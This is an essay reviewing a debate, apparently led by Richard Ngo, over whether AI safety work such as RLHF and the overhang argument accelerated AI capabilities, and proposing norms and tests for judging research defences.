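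Ngo thinks the trouble began when researchers started justifying their work directly by its consequences. MIRI had done little of this. Soares said in 2015 that MIRI guided its research by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Later researchers, influenced by effective altruism, were more likely to ask how a project would change the future. The future could go so many ways that an intelligent person can nearly always find one in which her project helps. Ngo adds that the alignment community was too charitable, and too afraid of criticising powerful people, to challenge these stories.

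Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike justified early work on RLHF as a step towards scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems that can do things people can't. According to Ngo, the work on scalable oversight mostly never followed. AI companies used RLHF to build chatbots that people wanted to talk to, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

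Christiano later defended the work by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe, because OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He believes the larger model had learned from good examples. But OpenAI called it simply GPT-3 in its announcement, and if it had no such training, the comparison is weak evidence against Christiano's claim. After a reader questioned him, Ngo also conceded that the small model may have learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it, which would make its true advantage much smaller. He still thinks Christiano should have discussed the result.

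Ngo found similar reasoning elsewhere:

- At OpenAI, researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. One justification was that a model that can look things up will be more honest. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT.
- At DeepMind, people argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Safety researchers then helped to build the company's first large language model and added reinforcement learning to a later one.
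- Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that its researchers were not making an existing assistant safer. They built one so that they would have something to align.

These cases don't all show insincerity. A reader who was at OpenAI remembered telling colleagues that the argument for WebGPT was bad, so the researchers had at least heard the objection. It is harder to know whether they believed their own argument.

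### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that would let AI advance suddenly once someone learned how to use them. Some safety researchers argued for making progress early to use up the stock, so that later progress would be slower and less dangerous. Christiano, for example, thought the world would be significantly better off if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion.

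Ngo considers this kind of reasoning very slippery. People who wanted to speed up one thing, such as algorithms or investment, tended to assume that something else would stay scarce and limit progress later. But safety advocates found reasons to speed up almost everything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of chips. Ngo thought Altman was sincere until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

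One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Everyone agreed that early work would make powerful AI arrive sooner, but the argument was that AI would then improve more slowly once it was close to being dangerous, because fewer chips would be available.

Suppose AI reaches a nearly dangerous level in 2028 and takes two years to get through it. If researchers had held back, AI would have reached that level in 2032, with many more chips, and got through it in one year. Holding back would have given people four more years to prepare beforehand and one year less to study nearly dangerous systems. Early progress is better only if the extra year of study is worth more than the four years of preparation.

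This makes the argument coherent, but it may still be wrong. Early progress can also attract money, as ChatGPT did, and so rebuild the stock of chips it was supposed to use up. Another reader thought the timing now looked about as bad as possible, since AI may start to improve itself just as spending on chips is growing fastest.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Ngo is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and that neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

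Several readers thought Christiano couldn't avoid the question of harm so easily. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and would rethink his career if they had made things worse. But he wasn't convinced that they had. Today's models mostly don't cause havoc, and many of them still reason in words people can read. Marks thought safety research deserved some of the credit. He also expected nearly any real progress in alignment to make AI more commercially valuable, so showing that safety work sped up AI isn't enough to determine whether it was a mistake.

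Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. He doubted that anyone could reliably work out what would have happened without the research. Another reader pointed out that this uncertainty makes rationalisation harder to prove. If the benefits of the research might have outweighed its harms, perhaps the researchers had just made a reasonable bet. Ngo replied that he could still judge how they argued, and said that the first version of Christiano's defence of RLHF didn't even mention ChatGPT. The omission is a good reason to trust the defence less, but it doesn't show whether RLHF did more good than harm.

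Another, less sinister explanation for the field's record is that capabilities may have been much easier to advance than alignment, so that even well-chosen safety research would have advanced capabilities more.

Raemon suggested looking at which problems companies would solve anyway. They have to fix faults that are obvious to customers and managers, so safety researchers who fix these sooner mostly help the companies move faster. Dai calls such problems legible. Companies have much less reason to work on illegible problems, which few people notice or understand. On this view, an advocate has a stronger case if nobody could sell the results of her research. A reader objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution. In that case, extra work on it may still be valuable.

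### Would agent foundations do better?

Ngo now favours research that seeks deep scientific understanding and is done by people with high integrity. He thinks agent foundations could help align neural networks, even though nobody needed that research to build them.

A reader saw a tension in this, because research that produces a powerful theory of intelligence could also speed up AI. For example, expected utility theory, which describes how a rational agent weighs uncertain outcomes, may have helped reinforcement learning by making sense of the idea of a reward. Another reader argued that scientific insights apply more widely than engineering tricks, so they could advance capabilities even more. Ngo said he had some intuitions about why agent foundations would help alignment more than capabilities, but admitted he still had to explain them.

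Dai also objected that MIRI had itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so the programme's supporters were not immune to dangerous plans. Ngo replied that this plan at least failed gracefully, because MIRI meant to solve the theory first and would not have used large amounts of computing power on something it didn't understand. MIRI never built its AI, which supports his point. But agent foundations may have done little harm partly because it has produced little that anyone can use, and its record doesn't show what would happen if it succeeded.

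Marks thought Ngo was too confident that he could recognise real progress by argument alone. Marks wanted researchers to show that their insights could produce practical results. By that standard, agent foundations has a weak case and RLHF has a strong one. But RLHF is Ngo's main example of what went wrong. A practical result shows that an idea works without showing that it makes anyone safer.

### Ngo's proposed norms

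Replying to an earlier critic, Ngo conceded that the critic had been closer to the truth than he was, but thought they both should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research. He now thinks nobody can use the label "alignment research" to tell good work from bad, and he proposes standards for the people who do the work rather than another definition.

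He wants people to treat arguments about small changes in impact as warily as a promise to make money from a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts, and to act as if they were choosing for many people, not just themselves. Someone following this rule would be less likely to join a harmful company to make it slightly better, because she would have to imagine everyone else doing the same. But the rule can also support joining. One reader imagined everyone who worried about AI leaving the companies, so that only people who didn't worry would be left to build it.

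Ngo also asks people to state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their decision if false, and to say publicly when a crux has failed or they have replaced it. Ngo argues that it would have been easier to respond when Anthropic advanced capabilities if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that the company would not. Ngo complained that no employee had publicly resigned over the change. In September 2026, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and raised the alarm about AI.

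Ngo thinks people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. He originally criticised Amodei for not holding back an important paper on how models improve with size, and contrasted this with MIRI's secrecy. He withdrew the criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, warned that this standard is hard to follow. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. It published none of these ideas and got almost no credit for its restraint, then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. People admire those who leave a powerful company in protest more than those who never joined. Another reader pointed out that Ngo had gained status from his criticisms too.

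In the discussion, Ngo went further and suggested treating any appeal to a hard-to-check alternative history as a rationalisation, unless the person making it had shown a lot of integrity. This would exclude too much, because every claim that work reduces existential risk, including Ngo's claims for agent foundations, depends on a comparison with a world in which the work didn't happen. Integrity is also hard to recognise, since people can choose principles that suit the job they already want. A better rule is to trust such comparisons less when the person making them benefits from them, and to ask for evidence that others can check.

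### Four tests

An advocate can make her defence easier to check before she knows how the research will turn out. RLHF is a useful example, though in hindsight the checks look easier than they would have been in 2018.

A modest defence should state its claim. For example, researchers working on RLHF could have said that it was worthwhile as a first step towards scalable oversight. That claim would not have justified hiring every available safety researcher to work on RLHF, and it would have become doubtful if the next step never came.

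A defence of a research agenda should name its crux. For RLHF, the crux was that it would do more for oversight than for the race to build powerful AI. Stating this would have directed attention to how companies were likely to use the method. Without it, a critic might have spent all her time on whether the method worked, which was never the main problem.

**Researchers should say in advance what result would end the programme.** For instance, RLHF researchers could have agreed to stop if, by 2022, companies were selling products based on RLHF and nobody had made substantial progress on overseeing systems more capable than people. The condition needs a date and a milestone that a useless programme would probably miss. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of being valuable, and 80% of valuable programmes but only 20% of useless ones would reach the milestone. Missing it should lower the estimate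 to 20%. If the milestone is so vague that 95% of valuable programmes and 90% of useless ones would claim to have reached it, a claim of success should raise the estimate only to about 51%.

**Outsiders can judge the defence**, but this is difficult in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how young researchers train, get funding and publish their own work within the same community. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that people who expect AGI to take off within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Yet their mistakes would be the hardest to correct later.

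An advocate should also ask outsiders questions they are able to answer. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers could judge the quality of MIRI's papers more easily than their importance. She should show outsiders each step by which her research is supposed to make the world safer, and ask different people about different steps. For example, a product manager with no opinion about alignment could have said whether companies would want to use RLHF.
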